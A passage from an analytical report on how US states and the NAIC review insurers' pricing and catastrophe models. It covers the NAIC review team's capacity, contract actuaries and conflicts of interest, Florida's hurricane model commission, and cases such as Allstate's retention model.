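| Accept no more than two initial reviews from one state in a calendar month, and favour states with fewer requests in the past six months | Share the service fairly |
| Keep at least four places a month for states that must respond within a short period, often 30 days | Let those states use the service |
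| Compare one state's version of a model with another's only if staff are free in the 30 days after the request | Save staff time |

A small group led by Tom Zuppan of Arizona revised the draft after the comment period, and the task force adopted the revised version that November with one abstention. The papers the NAIC published with the minutes link to the draft that went out for comment and mark changes only in the checklists, so the rationing rules were probably adopted as drafted.

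The first rule makes sense if the aim is to protect as many policyholders as possible, since one fault in a national insurer's model can affect customers in dozens of states. But it works against small departments when a regional insurer with a few modellers files in a state with no actuary. The team would normally turn that model away, even though this is where both sides are most likely to miss a mistake. The manual partly addresses this by allowing exceptions, for example when a smaller company tries an innovative method. It also helps that some small insurers use models from large vendors, which the team does review.

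The last rule limits the savings from the database. Andrews gave the example of an insurer that files one model in five states, where the first state's report can serve the other four. This works well if the five versions are identical. But if the insurer has changed some variables or factors for the fifth state, the reviewer there has to find the changes and decide whether the old report still applies. The team used to write comparison reports to help with this, but now does so only when it has time.

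The manual assumes that NAIC staff can get a filing through SERFF, but Florida's insurance office pointed out that some states don't use SERFF for rate filings. It asked whether the team would need direct access to those states' systems.

### Can the team keep up?

The NAIC doesn't publish the number of reviewers, the number of reviews or the length of the queue. Its *2025 annual report* gives the number of information requests its research library handled (180), but not the number of model reviews. Margin comments in the draft checklists appear under five sets of initials, which is weak evidence of the team's size. The manual requires the task force to examine the queue and staffing every quarter, so regulators should at least have those figures.

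The rules allow a rough calculation of the team's maximum load. "More than half" of the states means at least 26. If 26 states each used their full allowance of two initial reviews a month, the team would owe 52. Two follow-up places for each initial review would bring the total to 156 reviews a month.

Suppose an initial review takes three working days and each follow-up takes one. These are guesses, and a difficult model could take far longer. Each filing would then need five days, and 52 filings would need 260. At 20 working days a month, that is full-time work for 13 people. A team of five could handle 20 filings a month, which is less than one for each participating state.

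Demand is probably well below the maximum. Some states will seldom ask for reviews, and the database should prevent duplicate requests. If the 20 largest groups each introduced four new models a year, and one report on each model served every state, the team would have 80 initial reviews a year, or about seven a month, plus the vendors' models. Five people could do that comfortably. The workload depends heavily on how much insurers vary their models between states, so cutting back on comparison reports may create more work than it saves.

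The places for states with short deadlines are scarcer. If 13 of the 26 states had such deadlines, four places a month would guarantee each of those states one review about every three months.

Even a department that gets a place may run out of time. Suppose the analyst takes five days to assemble the documents, the team delivers its report on day 15, she sends her objections on day 17, and the insurer answers on day 27. If the team then takes its full 30 days, the follow-up arrives on day 57. Under a strict 30-day deemer, the filing would by then have counted as approved for almost four weeks. Illinois's new 60-day limit would leave the department three days to decide. A department with its own modeller could start reading the insurer's answers on day 28.

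The department might get round this by refusing the filing for lack of support, or by asking the insurer to waive the deadline, as Florida did. The NAIC also says it shortened the process in 2025 by replacing a series of reports with a fuller first one, which lets it better support states with 30-day limits. It hasn't published turnaround times to show how much faster the reviews are.

One alternative is to hire more reviewers, but the NAIC's 2026 budget added no posts for reviewing home and car insurance models. The budget, adopted in December 2025, added 17 posts, bringing the approved headcount to 576 (NAIC, 2025). Two of the new posts are for actuarial work on life insurance and annuities, and others are for investment analysis, flood insurance, disaster resilience and software. The NAIC may have added model reviewers earlier.

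The new posts will cost an average of about $173,000 each in salary and benefits in 2027. At that price, three more model reviewers would cost about $520,000 a year, or 0.3% of the NAIC's $186.3 million operating budget. Experienced actuaries may cost more, and the NAIC already expected its operating expenses to exceed revenue by $11.1 million. Still, an organisation of this size can afford a few extra reviewers, while 26 states would find it much harder to recruit and pay for them separately.

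### Do state reviewers learn from it?

Andrews told Actuarial Review that "knowledge gets transferred" through the team's reports. The team wants state reviewers to become more independent, and she thought they were, since they were asking more technical questions without its help. A reviewer who reads why the team questioned a holdout test in one filing can ask the same question about later filings, including those from insurers too small for the team to review.

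The NAIC also trains reviewers. In 2025 it finished a series of videos on GLMs. It has found them useful for financial and market conduct examiners as well as rate reviewers. Sandra Darby of Maine said in February 2026 that the training was very useful for her staff. At the time, regulators were planning a more basic course on rate filings, and George Bradner of Connecticut asked for a recording for new staff.

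Regulators learn about newer methods through a series of expert talks called the "Book Club". According to NAIC minutes, the sessions in spring and summer 2025 covered driving data, driver assistance technology, wildfire models and penalised regression. The NAIC's *2026 Proposed Charges* (2025) kept these webinars on the task force's list of duties. Regulators also meet privately, about once a month, to discuss particular filings. Citarella reported that they recently discussed a flood model more complex than any they had seen. Vendors can ask to present a new product at these meetings.

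The evidence that this support works is encouraging but thin. It comes from people who run the service or use it, such as Kevin Dyke of Michigan, who called the team a valuable resource. Nobody has published a test of reviewers before and after training. A researcher could use the kind of text analysis that Milliman did to compare participating states' objection letters from before and after they joined. The comparison would show whether regulators objected more often to faults in models and less often to missing exhibits. The NAIC's refusal to name the participating states makes that study difficult.

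### What insurers object to

Allstate welcomed the publication of the manual but objected to how little an insurer learns about a review of its own model. The insurer may not know the team is involved, and only regulators can see the report. Allstate asked for notice, a copy of the report and an earlier chance to explain the model. It said it could then improve later filings and tell other states that a report already existed.

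The request for notice and an early conversation is reasonable. An hour's call could clear up a misunderstanding that would otherwise take a month-long round of questions. Releasing the reports is riskier, because an insurer could quote a favourable passage against a state that had refused its rates for other reasons. The NAIC could reduce that risk by sending the insurer only the factual description of the model to check for errors. Keeping the reports secret also prevents the public from judging how often the team finds a serious fault.

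NAMIC, the mutual insurers' trade association, was more concerned about trade secrets. It praised Maine's agreement with the NAIC but said much of the agreement's strength came from Maine's statutes, and warned that other states' laws might be weaker. It wanted the manual to list each participating state and its legal authority to share information, and asked whether anyone would audit access to the database.

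The agreement already gives confidential material some protection. The material remains the state's property, and the NAIC may share it with other states only with the state's permission. If someone demands it in court, the NAIC must tell the state immediately and do its best to resist, although it may comply with a court order. These promises protect an insurer only as far as the state's own law allows, so NAMIC's request for a list of legal authorities was fair. The NAIC's draft left it to each state to disclose its participation.

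NAMIC and APCIA, the other large trade association, both disliked the focus on the 20 biggest insurance groups. NAMIC thought it unfair to treat insurers differently by size. APCIA argued that size is a poor guide to risk, since large companies can afford better modellers. It suggested choosing models partly by the insurer's complaint rate, or by a grade that the insurer's main regulator would give to its controls. Such a grade could help the team find weak insurers of any size. But size, though crude, is easy to look up, whereas regulators would have to grade hundreds of insurers consistently, and examiners are still learning how to assess controls over models.

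NAMIC added that, in its members' experience, NAIC reviews tend to be slower than the states' own, and that the monthly caps could cause further delay. The comparison may be unfair, because states have the most reason to send the team their hardest models. A state's review can also be quick because nobody there examined the model closely. Lifting the caps without adding staff would only move the wait from one state's filings to another's.

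The broadest complaint was that the expertise should be in the state departments. NAMIC urged them to rebuild their own staffs, and later warned that actuarial reviews by NAIC employees risked centralising work that belongs to the states. *Summary of Comments on the Proposed 2026 NAIC Budget* (White, Johnston and Thompson, 2025) replied that the NAIC has no regulatory authority and that its staff assist regulators at the regulators' "sole discretion and direction".

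That is legally correct, but a department with no modeller has little basis for disagreeing with a technical report. Relying on one team also means that a fault it misses can go unnoticed in every state. Suppose five states receive the same faulty model, and each has a 30% chance of finding the fault on its own. On average 1.5 of them will find it, and the chance that all five miss it is about 17%. If they all rely on one NAIC report with a 60% chance of finding the fault, an average of three states will learn of it, but there is a 40% chance that none will.

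The shared report is better for most customers in this example. It would be better still if one or two of the five states also examined the model themselves and uploaded their findings, which the database already allows. Those states would need to employ their own modellers and pay them enough to stay.

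## What do outside consultants and expert panels add, and what do they cost in independence?

A department that cannot recruit a modeller can hire one as a consultant. Florida's insurance office used contract actuaries to work through its backlog. The department usually chooses the firm, decides which filings the firm will review and pays for the work, although many states can make an insurer pay for outside experts in a financial examination. The consultant checks the data and method, then drafts objections or writes a report, and an official decides whether to approve the rates.

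Outside consultants give a department skills it would struggle to keep on staff. But they may work for insurers the rest of the year, and the department may have nobody who can check their work.

### Contracted actuaries

In the NAIC's survey for 2020, departments reported employing 97.5 property and casualty actuaries and having about 26 more under contract. Contractors therefore made up about one in five of the actuaries available for home and car insurance. Sixteen states had at least part of a contract actuary's time.

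| Department, end of 2020 | Property and casualty actuaries employed | Property and casualty actuaries contracted | Property and casualty analysts employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Rhode Island | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Michigan | 0 | 2.5 | 8 |
| Wyoming | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Idaho | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Georgia | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| New York | 14 | 1.7 | 33 |

Idaho's figure amounts to one day a week. Seven states had no property and casualty actuary of either kind: Arkansas, Georgia, New Mexico, Oklahoma, Utah, Vermont and Virginia.

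Delaware relied on contractors most. Its insurance department had 131 contract staff and 107 employees. It employed no actuaries but contracted 24, including 16 for life and health insurance. Many insurers are legally based in Delaware, so much of this work was probably about solvency. The counts may also include people who worked for the state only part of the time.

Public budgets can be a poor guide to what outside experts cost. The Maryland General Assembly's *Analysis of the FY 2026 Maryland Executive Budget* (2025) lists a saving of $444,000 from seven fewer contractual positions at the state's insurance regulator. That is about $63,000 per position, too little for most actuaries, and the positions could have involved any kind of work.

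By a rough calculation, hiring consultants saves money for departments that review few difficult models. If a firm charges $400 an hour and a difficult model takes 40 hours, each review costs $16,000. If a staff actuary costs $200,000 a year with benefits, contracting out is cheaper for up to 12 such models a year. A small state with five would pay consultants $80,000, while a large state with 40 would pay $640,000 for work that one employee could almost do alone.

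Consultants can also do work that the NAIC's free review team doesn't, such as reviewing regional insurers' models and testing for racial disparities. A department can require in the contract that the consultant testify if the insurer demands a hearing.

### Why claims cannot settle the matter for a catastrophe model

Departments need outside help most with catastrophe models, which draw on sciences that few actuaries have studied. The hazard part of a hurricane model simulates thousands of possible years of storms and the wind speed at each address. The vulnerability part estimates how much damage a given wind speed does to a given type of building. The financial part applies the policy's deductible and limits to calculate what the insurer would pay.

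Take a $300,000 house with a $6,000 deductible. A severe storm does $30,000 of damage, so the insurer pays $24,000. A weaker one does $9,000 of damage, and the insurer pays $3,000. If the house meets 100 severe storms and 500 weaker ones in 10,000 simulated years, the average annual loss is

(100 × $24,000 + 500 × $3,000) / 10,000 = $390

Suppose the hazard part is wrong and the house should meet 150 severe storms. The average loss would then be $510, or 31% more. An insurer with 30 years of claims could not tell which storm frequency was right, because the chance of seeing no severe storm in that time is 74% at the lower frequency and 64% at the higher one. Having more houses in the same area helps less than one might expect, because a single storm hits them all.

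Claims are better for checking the vulnerability part, since one hurricane damages thousands of buildings and a modeller can compare the damage with the predictions. Even then, a model can match past losses for the wrong reasons. If the hazard part makes predicted losses 25% too high and the vulnerability part makes them 20% too low, the errors cancel (1.25 × 0.80 = 1). The total for past storms looks right, but the model will misprice any house affected by only one of the errors.

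A reviewer therefore has to judge the meteorology, engineering and statistics separately, as well as the code that joins them. No insurance department would have enough work to keep specialists in all these fields busy.

### How Florida reviews a hurricane model

In 1995, Florida's legislature created a standing panel for this purpose, the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology. The law provides for 12 members (Florida Senate, *Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology*, 2025). Five are academics in statistics, meteorology, computer system design, insurance finance and structural engineering. Three are actuaries, one each from the insurance office, an insurer and the advisory council of the state's hurricane catastrophe fund, which reimburses insurers for part of their hurricane losses. The other four are the state's insurance consumer advocate and one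 official each from the fund, the emergency management agency and Citizens, the state-backed insurer. Members receive expenses but no pay.

The commission publishes its standards before it reviews a model and revises them every odd-numbered year. Its *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025) has 38 standards in six groups, including two on the use of AI. Some standards take little expertise to check. For example, the 2023 edition required a model's postal codes to be no more than 24 months out of date. Others need a specialist, such as the rule that each part of a model must be sound without compensating for bias in another part.

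One example is the review of the Florida Public Hurricane Loss Model, built by researchers at several universities and led from Florida International University. They submitted version 8.3 in November 2024. At a meeting on 3 January 2025, the commission listed four deficiencies, its term for missing documentation, such as a form with no response. The researchers corrected all four. Missing the deadline would have ended the review. The commission can also list "issues" about whether the model works and is theoretically sound, and it raised one about AI.

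The commission then sends outside experts, called the Professional Team, to question the modellers in person. According to the commission's *Professional Team Report* (2025), five team members met with 14 people representing the public model on 27 to 29 May. The five covered meteorology, building damage, statistics, actuarial science and computing.

They had sent questions in advance, including one about the assumption that every manufactured home is "single-wide", the smaller of the common sizes. The modellers replied that a home with twice the size and value suffers about twice the damage, so the proportion lost is similar.

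The experts also examined the separate changes that made up the total. The new version raised estimated average hurricane losses across the state by only 0.8%, but updated storm records had raised them by 4.2% and treating more older buildings as retrofitted had lowered them by 3.5%. A busy rate reviewer who saw only the total might conclude that little had changed, though the two changes would not cancel out for every owner. The model also treats any roof more than 25 years old as replaced, so it may understate the risk to someone who still has the original.

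Over three days, the specialists asked questions that few insurance departments could have asked, but the published answers are less satisfying. The modellers had validated their predictions for interiors and utilities without any damage observations from after 2004, and their repair costs came from 2008 data. The team discussed why the 2008 data was still suitable and marked the standard as verified, but its entry doesn't give the reasoning, so readers have to trust its judgment. Old cost data may be harmless if the model needs only the ratio of repair cost to building value.

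Modellers refused to discuss trade secrets at public meetings, where competitors could attend. They were willing to reveal everything if the information stayed confidential and under their control, so the legislature exempted discussions of trade secrets from the state's open-meeting and public-records laws.

Under the precautions in the commission's *Commission Structure* (2025), staff clear the room, nobody may use a phone or laptop except for the meeting, and the modeller collects everyone's notes before they leave. Staff make an audio recording, which is exempt from disclosure, but no transcript. The modeller answers members' questions, and the Professional Team attends to confirm that the answers match what it saw during the visit.

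Members can also attend a visit as observers and question the modeller separately, as one arranged to do for another model's review in spring 2025. But they may not discuss the model with each other during the visit, and the team may not discuss proprietary information with them. These rules protect the modeller's secrets and stop one member from gaining undue influence, but they also make it harder for members who lack a specialism to learn from those who have it. Since the closed session doesn't require a quorum, a member can miss it and still vote.

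The commission votes in public by roll call, at least once for each of the six groups of standards, and any member can ask for a separate vote on a particular standard. A majority of the members present decides each vote. The model has to meet every standard that applies to it, and a modeller whose model fails can appeal with new information.

The commission calls an accepted model "accurate and reliable". "Accurate" means that the model meets the standards, which the commission says does not necessarily mean that it agrees exactly with known facts. "Reliable" means that the model gives statistically similar results each time, without known bias. These definitions are honest, given how little insurance claims can prove, but a policyholder who heard that the state had found a model accurate would probably expect more.

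### What is left for the rate reviewer

In their rate filings, insurers must use modeling methods that the commission has accepted and may not adjust them. The insurance office still makes the final decision on rates, but it can concentrate on how the insurer applied the model. The law lets the office depart from the commission's standards if a preponderance of the evidence shows that the insurer applied them wrongly.

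This is a much easier job. A reviewer can compare the version number in the filing with the one the commission accepted, and check that the insurer entered the right building types and roof ages, because a model will give the wrong price for a wooden house recorded as brick. The Florida Office of Insurance Regulation had 314 positions and a budget of $50 million in late 2025, and it would waste much of that expertise and money by examining the same hurricane model again for every insurer that used it.

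The Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund also relies on the panel, because it sets the premiums it charges insurers partly from accepted models (Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund, 2025). The fund pays the commission's expenses and provides its staff, so an organisation that uses the results of the review also funds it. This is less worrying than if the modeller paid, because the fund needs estimates that are neither too high nor too low.

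The commission can also respond quickly to small changes. Between June 2025 and May 2026, Moody's repeatedly asked it to accept an unchanged hurricane model on updated software. The acting chair, Sean Martin, assessed each update with two members of the Professional Team and approved nine sets of updates, each within 5 to 21 days of the request (Martin, 2025). The question was narrow, since he was deciding only whether the new software was functionally equivalent to the old, but few states have any such check on updates from the vendors their insurers use.

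### Five empty seats

The panel lost much of its expertise in 2025. In January, a statistician chaired the panel and an insurer's actuary was vice chair, according to its list of *Commission Members* (2025). By late June both seats were empty, along with those for insurance finance, meteorology and computer system design. All five were still vacant in May 2026.

Florida's chief financial officer fills these five seats, and the members' terms end when the officer who appointed them leaves. The state changed chief financial officers in 2025, which probably explains why so many seats became vacant at the same time. Staggered terms would prevent this.

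Seven members remained, the minimum for a quorum, so a single absence could stop the commission from voting. The seven included two actuaries and a structural engineer, but no statistician, meteorologist or computer scientist. The commission adopted its 2025 standards, including those on AI, with these seven members.

The Professional Team still had 11 experts, with at least one in each science the panel lacked, and it helps to draft the standards, so the quality of the technical work may have held up. But the panel was supposed to be able to question the team's conclusions, and its members had become much less able to do so. An expert panel can end up approving whatever its consultants conclude without anyone intending it.

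### California's wildfire models

California long required insurers to base the catastrophe part of their home insurance prices on past losses. It now allows catastrophe models in wildfire pricing, but the California Department of Insurance reviews each model before insurers may use it in their filings. The department's *2025 Annual Report of the Commissioner* (2025) presents the commissioner's wider programme, the Sustainable Insurance Strategy, as a way to stabilise the market by modernising the department's tools.

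The main difference from Florida is that California's model review is run by the department that also decides on rates, so the reviewers can use what they learn when an insurer files. They also work for a commissioner whose plan to bring insurers back to areas they have left includes approving models. Florida's panel is further from that pressure, though its vacancies show that it still depends on politicians.

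California's Proposition 103, which voters passed in 1988, provides another safeguard by letting consumer groups intervene in rate proceedings and recover reasonable costs, including fees for their own experts. Consultants have good reason to be careful when they know another expert will look for mistakes. Florida gives its consumer advocate a seat on the commission and access to trade secrets, but that one official has to keep up with every discipline.

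The Los Angeles fires of 2025, which the commissioner called "a real-time proving-ground" for his strategy, are a good test of how wildfire models estimate vulnerability, because investigators can compare the houses that burned with those that survived. They are a much weaker test of frequency estimates. One terrible fire season is consistent with a model that predicts such a season every 50 years and with one that predicts it every 100, although using the second model would roughly halve the part of the price that covers such seasons.

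### When the same firms serve both sides

Few organisations build catastrophe models. Six had hurricane models that met Florida's 2023 standards, and one of those was the public model. Insurers, reinsurers and state-backed insurers all buy models from the same few vendors, so it is hard to find an adviser with no ties to any of them.

A case from Texas shows how closely advisers can be connected to the models being considered. The Texas Windstorm Insurance Association, a state-created insurer for coastal property, has to estimate its probable maximum loss, here the loss it has a 1-in-50 chance of exceeding in a year. In October 2025, after a presentation from Aon, the association's modelling vendor, one of its committees recommended combining four vendors' models (Insurance Journal, *TWIA Committee Recommends Method for Determining PML for 2026 Storm Season*, 2025). One of the four came from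 Impact Forecasting, which Aon owns.

The recommended method limits the harm this could do. The models with the highest and lowest results each get a weight of 20%, and the other two get 30% each. If one model's result were 10% too high, the combined figure would be only about 2% or 3% too high. The state's insurance commissioner could also impose a different method, but she would need someone on her staff, or another adviser, to tell her whether it was better.

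Ordinary rate reviews have the same problem. A firm that reviews one insurer's filing for a state may hope to sell its services to that insurer next year. It may also have built a similar model for a competitor and be reluctant to criticise a method it uses itself. Even an honest consultant may be too lenient because she regards her firm's usual practice as reasonable.

Experience with insurers also makes consultants useful, because someone who has built pricing models knows which shortcuts modellers take and where assumptions are likely to be weak. A rule against hiring anyone who had worked for an insurer would exclude many of the best reviewers. Consultants have reputations to protect, and a department can stop using a firm that misses obvious faults.

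Florida accepts that commission members will have what it calls general conflicts. Members must vote unless they have a "special" conflict, such as a direct financial gain or loss for themselves, a relative or an employer. The commission's academic members must by law come from the state's universities, and researchers at some of the same universities help build the public model. In January 2025 the chair taught at Florida State University, which also employed a scientist on the model's team. Such a link isn't evidence of bias, and the field is so small that excluding everyone who has one would rule out many qualified people and might leave nobody to vote.

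The commission deals with the risk partly by barring members, modellers and the Professional Team from approaching each other directly outside the organised visits and meetings. The team contracts with the state agency that houses the commission, so the modeller under review does not choose or employ its reviewers. A third-party AI evaluator that depends on developers for its contracts lacks this protection.

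The NAIC has begun to tighten its rules on outside contractors. In August 2025, the accounting firm Forvis Mazars (2025) reported that regulators had released draft guidelines on overseeing them, managing their conflicts of interest and protecting confidential information. The drafts are part of the NAIC's accreditation programme, which checks whether states supervise insurers' finances properly. They cover financial analysis and examinations, so they would not apply to a consultant who reviews pricing models.

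A department could apply the same ideas to rate reviews without waiting for the NAIC. It could require the firm to list its insurance clients, say whether it has worked on the model or a competing one, and agree not to work for the insurer for a year afterwards. For an important filing, it could pay two firms with different clients to review the model separately. At the prices above, the second review would cost $16,000.

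### What a department has to know to hire a consultant

If a department asks a consultant only whether a model is reasonable, the consultant can truthfully say yes even if the insurer's filed prices depart from the model. The department needs to also ask about the filed prices and say which customers it is worried about. An analyst who has reviewed rates for years could write those instructions.

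Judging the answer is harder. If a consultant reports only the average effect of an old roof, the employee who receives the report won't ask for separate results unless she knows that an average can hide a much larger surcharge for some owners. She needs to understand what each test can miss and have the confidence to send the report back.

The department's reviewer also has to connect the outside experts' report to the rest of the filing. If an insurer uses a hurricane model that assumes old roofs have been replaced, and separately adds a surcharge for old roofs, the two conflict. A meteorologist might never see the surcharge, and an actuary who looked only at the rating plan might not know about the assumption. The reviewer is the most likely to see both.

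The NAIC hired Bridgeway Analytics, a consulting firm, to help a group of regulators write principles for the formulas that set insurers' capital requirements. Four insurance departments were among the 16 organisations that commented on the draft. Regulators objected that some of the principles overreached, and Bridgeway was to redraft them. The regulators could object because they already understood what the formulas were for.

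On this evidence, a department needs at least one employee with real training in statistical modelling, even if consultants do most of the reviews. Delaware's two property and casualty analysts, however good, would find it hard to challenge eight actuaries on technical points. The department should also keep the consultant's calculations, code and notes so that it doesn't pay for the same work again at the next review.

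That employee could also test the consultants. She could take an old filing whose faults the department already knows, remove the correspondence that reveals them, and pay a firm to review it. For the price of one review, the department would learn whether the firm catches faults such as a forbidden variable or an unexplained surcharge.

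## Does review catch faults and change what insurers do?

Pennsylvania's dispute with insurers over "unknown" customers provides some of the clearest recent evidence that reviewers find faults. The state's insurance department refused to approve one filing until the insurer dropped its surcharge of more than 1,000% for unknown territory.

That review passes all four tests of a meaningful review. The department had the rating factors, saw that one was absurd and got it removed before anyone paid a premium based on it. The benefit may have been small, but the department didn't say how many customers would have fallen into that class.

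### When a factor of 1.00 is a surcharge

Smaller surcharges are harder to see. Minutes from the NAIC (2025) record an exchange that August between Michael McKenney of Pennsylvania and Roosevelt Mosley, a consulting actuary speaking at the request of APCIA, the insurers' trade group. McKenney gave the example of a variable with two factors, 0.97 for customers who earn a discount and 1.00 for those who don't, and asked whether 1.00 is neutral for someone whose data is missing. Mosley said he would prefer the average, which is 0.985 if half the customers are in each group.

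The insurer raises its base rate to pay for the discount, so a customer whose status is unknown and who gets a factor of 1.00 pays about 1.5% more than she would with 0.985, the same as if she had failed to qualify. A customer unknown on ten such variables would pay about 16% too much.

Real surcharges can be larger. In a letter that the NAIC (2025) published, McKenney described a car insurance filing that based prices partly on how long the customer had owned her car. If she had owned it for at least three years but the vendor didn't know this, she would pay 13.8% too much for bodily injury cover and 16.3% too much for comprehensive cover, even though the insurer could have asked her for this information on the application.

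McKenney also asked Mosley whether a variable is valid if a quarter of the data is missing. Mosley answered that the other three quarters of customers get a more accurate price, and McKenney replied that one quarter do not.

Much of this disagreement depends on the factor given to customers whose data is missing. If they are a random mix and receive the average factor, they pay about what they would have paid without the variable, and Mosley's argument is a good one. If they receive a factor of 1.00, they help fund other customers' discounts. Mosley added that missing data can be informative, for example when records for old vehicles don't exist, and the average factor may then be wrong.

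McKenney proposed barring any variable with more than 10% of customers unknown and tolerating unknown classes below 2.5%. Between those limits, the insurer would have to ask the customer for the missing information or tell her what it was. Pennsylvania's final guidance is looser. According to AAIS's *Pennsylvania Issues Filing Guidance for Unknown Risk Classifications* (2026), insurers should not file a variable if 40% or more of policies would be unknown, and the department will not object if the share is 10% or less. The score that a vendor couldn't supply for 45% of one insurer's policies would still fail, but a score missing for 30%, which McKenney's proposal would have barred, could pass.

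Some departments lack the staff to make even this check, so customers elsewhere are probably paying surcharges that Pennsylvania has refused.

### Allstate's retention model

A 2013 car insurance filing allows a better comparison between states, because Allstate proposed versions of the same method across the country. The company had built a new risk model and used it to calculate an "indicated" premium for each customer in Maryland. It proposed to move each customer only part of the way from her current price to the indicated premium, using a factor called Complementary Group Rating. The table of factors ran to 1,101 pages. Allstate based the factor partly on a "retention model", which estimated how likely a customer was to stay after a price change.

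Allstate said it wanted to protect customers from sudden premium increases. Maryland's regulators asked for more information, and the company supplied current, indicated and proposed premiums for about 93,000 policies. In May 2014 the regulators refused the filing as unfairly discriminatory, because Allstate would limit increases differently for customers with the same risk.

The Markup (2020), a news organisation that investigates technology, and Consumer Reports later analysed those premiums. They found that 52.5% of customers were due a reduction, and that the median reduction due was about $150 every six months. Allstate proposed a median reduction of $1.92 for these customers, and none of their premiums would have fallen by more than half a percent. Most other customers would have paid up to 5% more. About 2% of all customers, each already paying at least $1,883.97 every six months,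 would have paid 9.5% to 20% more.

The analysts then fitted a small decision tree, using each customer's current premium, the gap between the current and indicated premiums, and a few personal characteristics. The Markup reported that the tree put 99.69% of the policies held back for testing into the right group. For customers due a large increase, the current premium was the main factor separating a 5% rise from a 20% one.

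Two 32-year-old men in the same county, for example, were both due increases of about 22%, but the one paying $2,617 would have paid 20.0% more and the one paying $814 only 4.8% more. The Markup called the result a "suckers list", which is a little unfair for this pair, since both men would still have paid less than their indicated premium. Customers due reductions have a stronger complaint, since they would have lost more than $10.5 million in the first six months.

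To find this, Maryland's reviewers had to ask for the premiums and compare what the risk model indicated with what Allstate wanted to charge, much as they would for a single roof surcharge. They didn't have to take the retention model apart. The Markup looked through hundreds of Allstate filings and didn't find that detail in any other, so it couldn't establish whether the retention models in other states worked the same way.

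| State | What regulators did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland | Obtained premiums for every customer | Refused the plan in 2014 |
| Florida | Told Allstate they intended to refuse | Allstate withdrew the plan |
| Louisiana | Asked how the plan worked and whether other states had refused it | Allstate withdrew the plan |
| Georgia | Asked whether the plan used price optimization | Refused the plan in 2019 |
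| Arkansas | Said state law did not prohibit such plans | Allowed a retention model |
| New Mexico | Approved the filing without review, as they normally did | Did not know whether Allstate was using a retention model |

"Price optimization" means setting prices partly by how much a customer will tolerate before leaving. By 2020 at least 18 states and Washington, D.C., had publicly prohibited it, but a prohibition works only if someone can recognise the practice in a filing. Allstate told Georgia that its plan was not price optimization and that regulators should accept it because each variable in it was lawful, but Georgia refused the plan.

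Regulators also had trouble learning from each other. In February 2015 Allstate told Louisiana that no state had disapproved the method, and that the company had withdrawn the plan in Maryland. Maryland had sent a denial letter, but its public record listed the filing as "withdrawn" and left the letter out. Rich Piazza, Louisiana's chief actuary, said of insurers that "they just don't tell you unless you ask the right set of questions".

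### An approval that California later regretted

California approved an Allstate car insurance plan in 2011. Customers sued in 2015, and a federal court referred the dispute to the state's insurance commissioner. The Markup's *Newly Public Documents Allege Allstate Overcharged Loyal California Customers $1 billion* (2022) reports that the insurance department's senior casualty actuary, Edward Cimini, then testified that the rates had been unfairly discriminatory. He said Allstate gave smaller discounts than its costs justified to drivers with more than 39 years of experience, a group unlikely to shop around.

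Allan Schwartz, an actuary working for the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, estimated that customers had paid about $1 billion too much over a decade. Allstate denied using price optimization and pointed out that the department had approved the plan without raising the issue. The company settled for $25 million, which doesn't establish which side was right. *$25 Million Class Action Settlement Regarding Allstate Auto Insurance Pricing*, by the customers' law firm, TZ Legal, puts the number of policyholders covered at over 1.2 million. The settlement is 2.5% of Schwartz's estimate and comes to about $21 per policyholder before legal costs.

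If Cimini was right, one of the country's largest insurance departments, which can reject rates before they take effect, missed a material fault for years. It may have done so for reasons other than a shortage of staff. Cimini had read internal company documents and employees' sworn testimony, and the 2011 reviewers probably had neither. The experience discount used a characteristic that California allows, so checking for forbidden variables would not have revealed the fault. A reviewer would have had to ask why Allstate chose those particular discounts.

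An approval can also make a missed fault harder to correct. In July 2025 a federal appeals court ruled for Geico against drivers who wanted larger premium refunds for the pandemic lockdowns. The court held that the commissioner's approval of the rates barred the claim under California's unfair competition law (Kim, 2025, *9th Circ. Backs Geico Win In COVID Auto Rebate Class Action*). There is good reason for such a rule, because an insurer should be able to rely on a regulator's decision. But when a regulator approves rates carelessly, customers may lose a right to sue.

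### Do stricter laws lower premiums?

Individual cases show that review can work or fail, but not how often. Researchers have compared states with different laws, and the best-known comparison is in health insurance. Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2015), in *States with stronger health insurance rate review authority experienced lower premiums*, combined insurers' filings with a record of each state's powers from 2010 to 2013. They compiled this record by reading statutes, regulations and bulletins and sending every state a questionnaire, according to the Petris Center (2015) at Berkeley.

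They compared two groups of states. States in the first group had prior approval and a loss ratio requirement, a rule about the share of premiums that insurers spend on medical claims. States in the second group either had no power to review rates or had a file-and-use law that gave them no power to block rates.

| Powers over individual health insurance | Adjusted premium, 2010 | Adjusted premium, 2013 | Change |
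|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval and a loss ratio requirement | $3,526 | $3,452 | −2.1% |
| No review, or file-and-use only | $3,422 | $3,683 | +7.6% |

The states with stronger powers began with higher premiums than the other group and ended with lower ones. Their premiums averaged $3,489 over the whole period, compared with $3,617 in the other group. They also grew by almost ten percentage points less, a difference large enough to take seriously.

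It is much weaker evidence that reviewers found faults, because a reviewer can enforce a loss ratio requirement, and so hold down prices, without examining a model. If an insurer must spend 80% of premiums on claims and expects $800 in claims per customer, it can't charge more than $1,000. States that chose to tighten their laws may also have been holding down health costs in other ways, and many received federal grants for rate review in the same years.

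The evidence on home and car insurance is thinner. Norman Niami of APCIA told regulators that average rate increases in 2023 were about 1% lower in prior approval states than in use-and-file states, according to minutes from the NAIC (2026). This is a simple comparison from a trade group, and insurers' losses may have differed between the two groups of states.

In *Pricing of Climate Risk Insurance*, Oh, Sen and Tenekedjieva (2022) tried more carefully to isolate the effect of regulation on homeowners insurance. Using rate filings, prices by postal area and two statistical strategies, they found that insurers in stricter states change their rates less often and by less after losses, and make up for this by raising rates in states with looser rules. In an earlier version, they reported that rates reflected risk least in the states with the most restrictive regulation.

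If insurers make up for low rates in stricter states by charging more elsewhere, homeowners in other states partly pay for the stricter states' lower premiums, and some of the increases that regulators held back were justified. State regulators dispute that insurers do this. The NAIC concluded in its June 2026 draft that states design and review rates to reflect the expected cost of risk where the policy is sold. NAMIC, the mutual insurers' association, told regulators that insurers do not raise one state's rates to pay for another's catastrophes.

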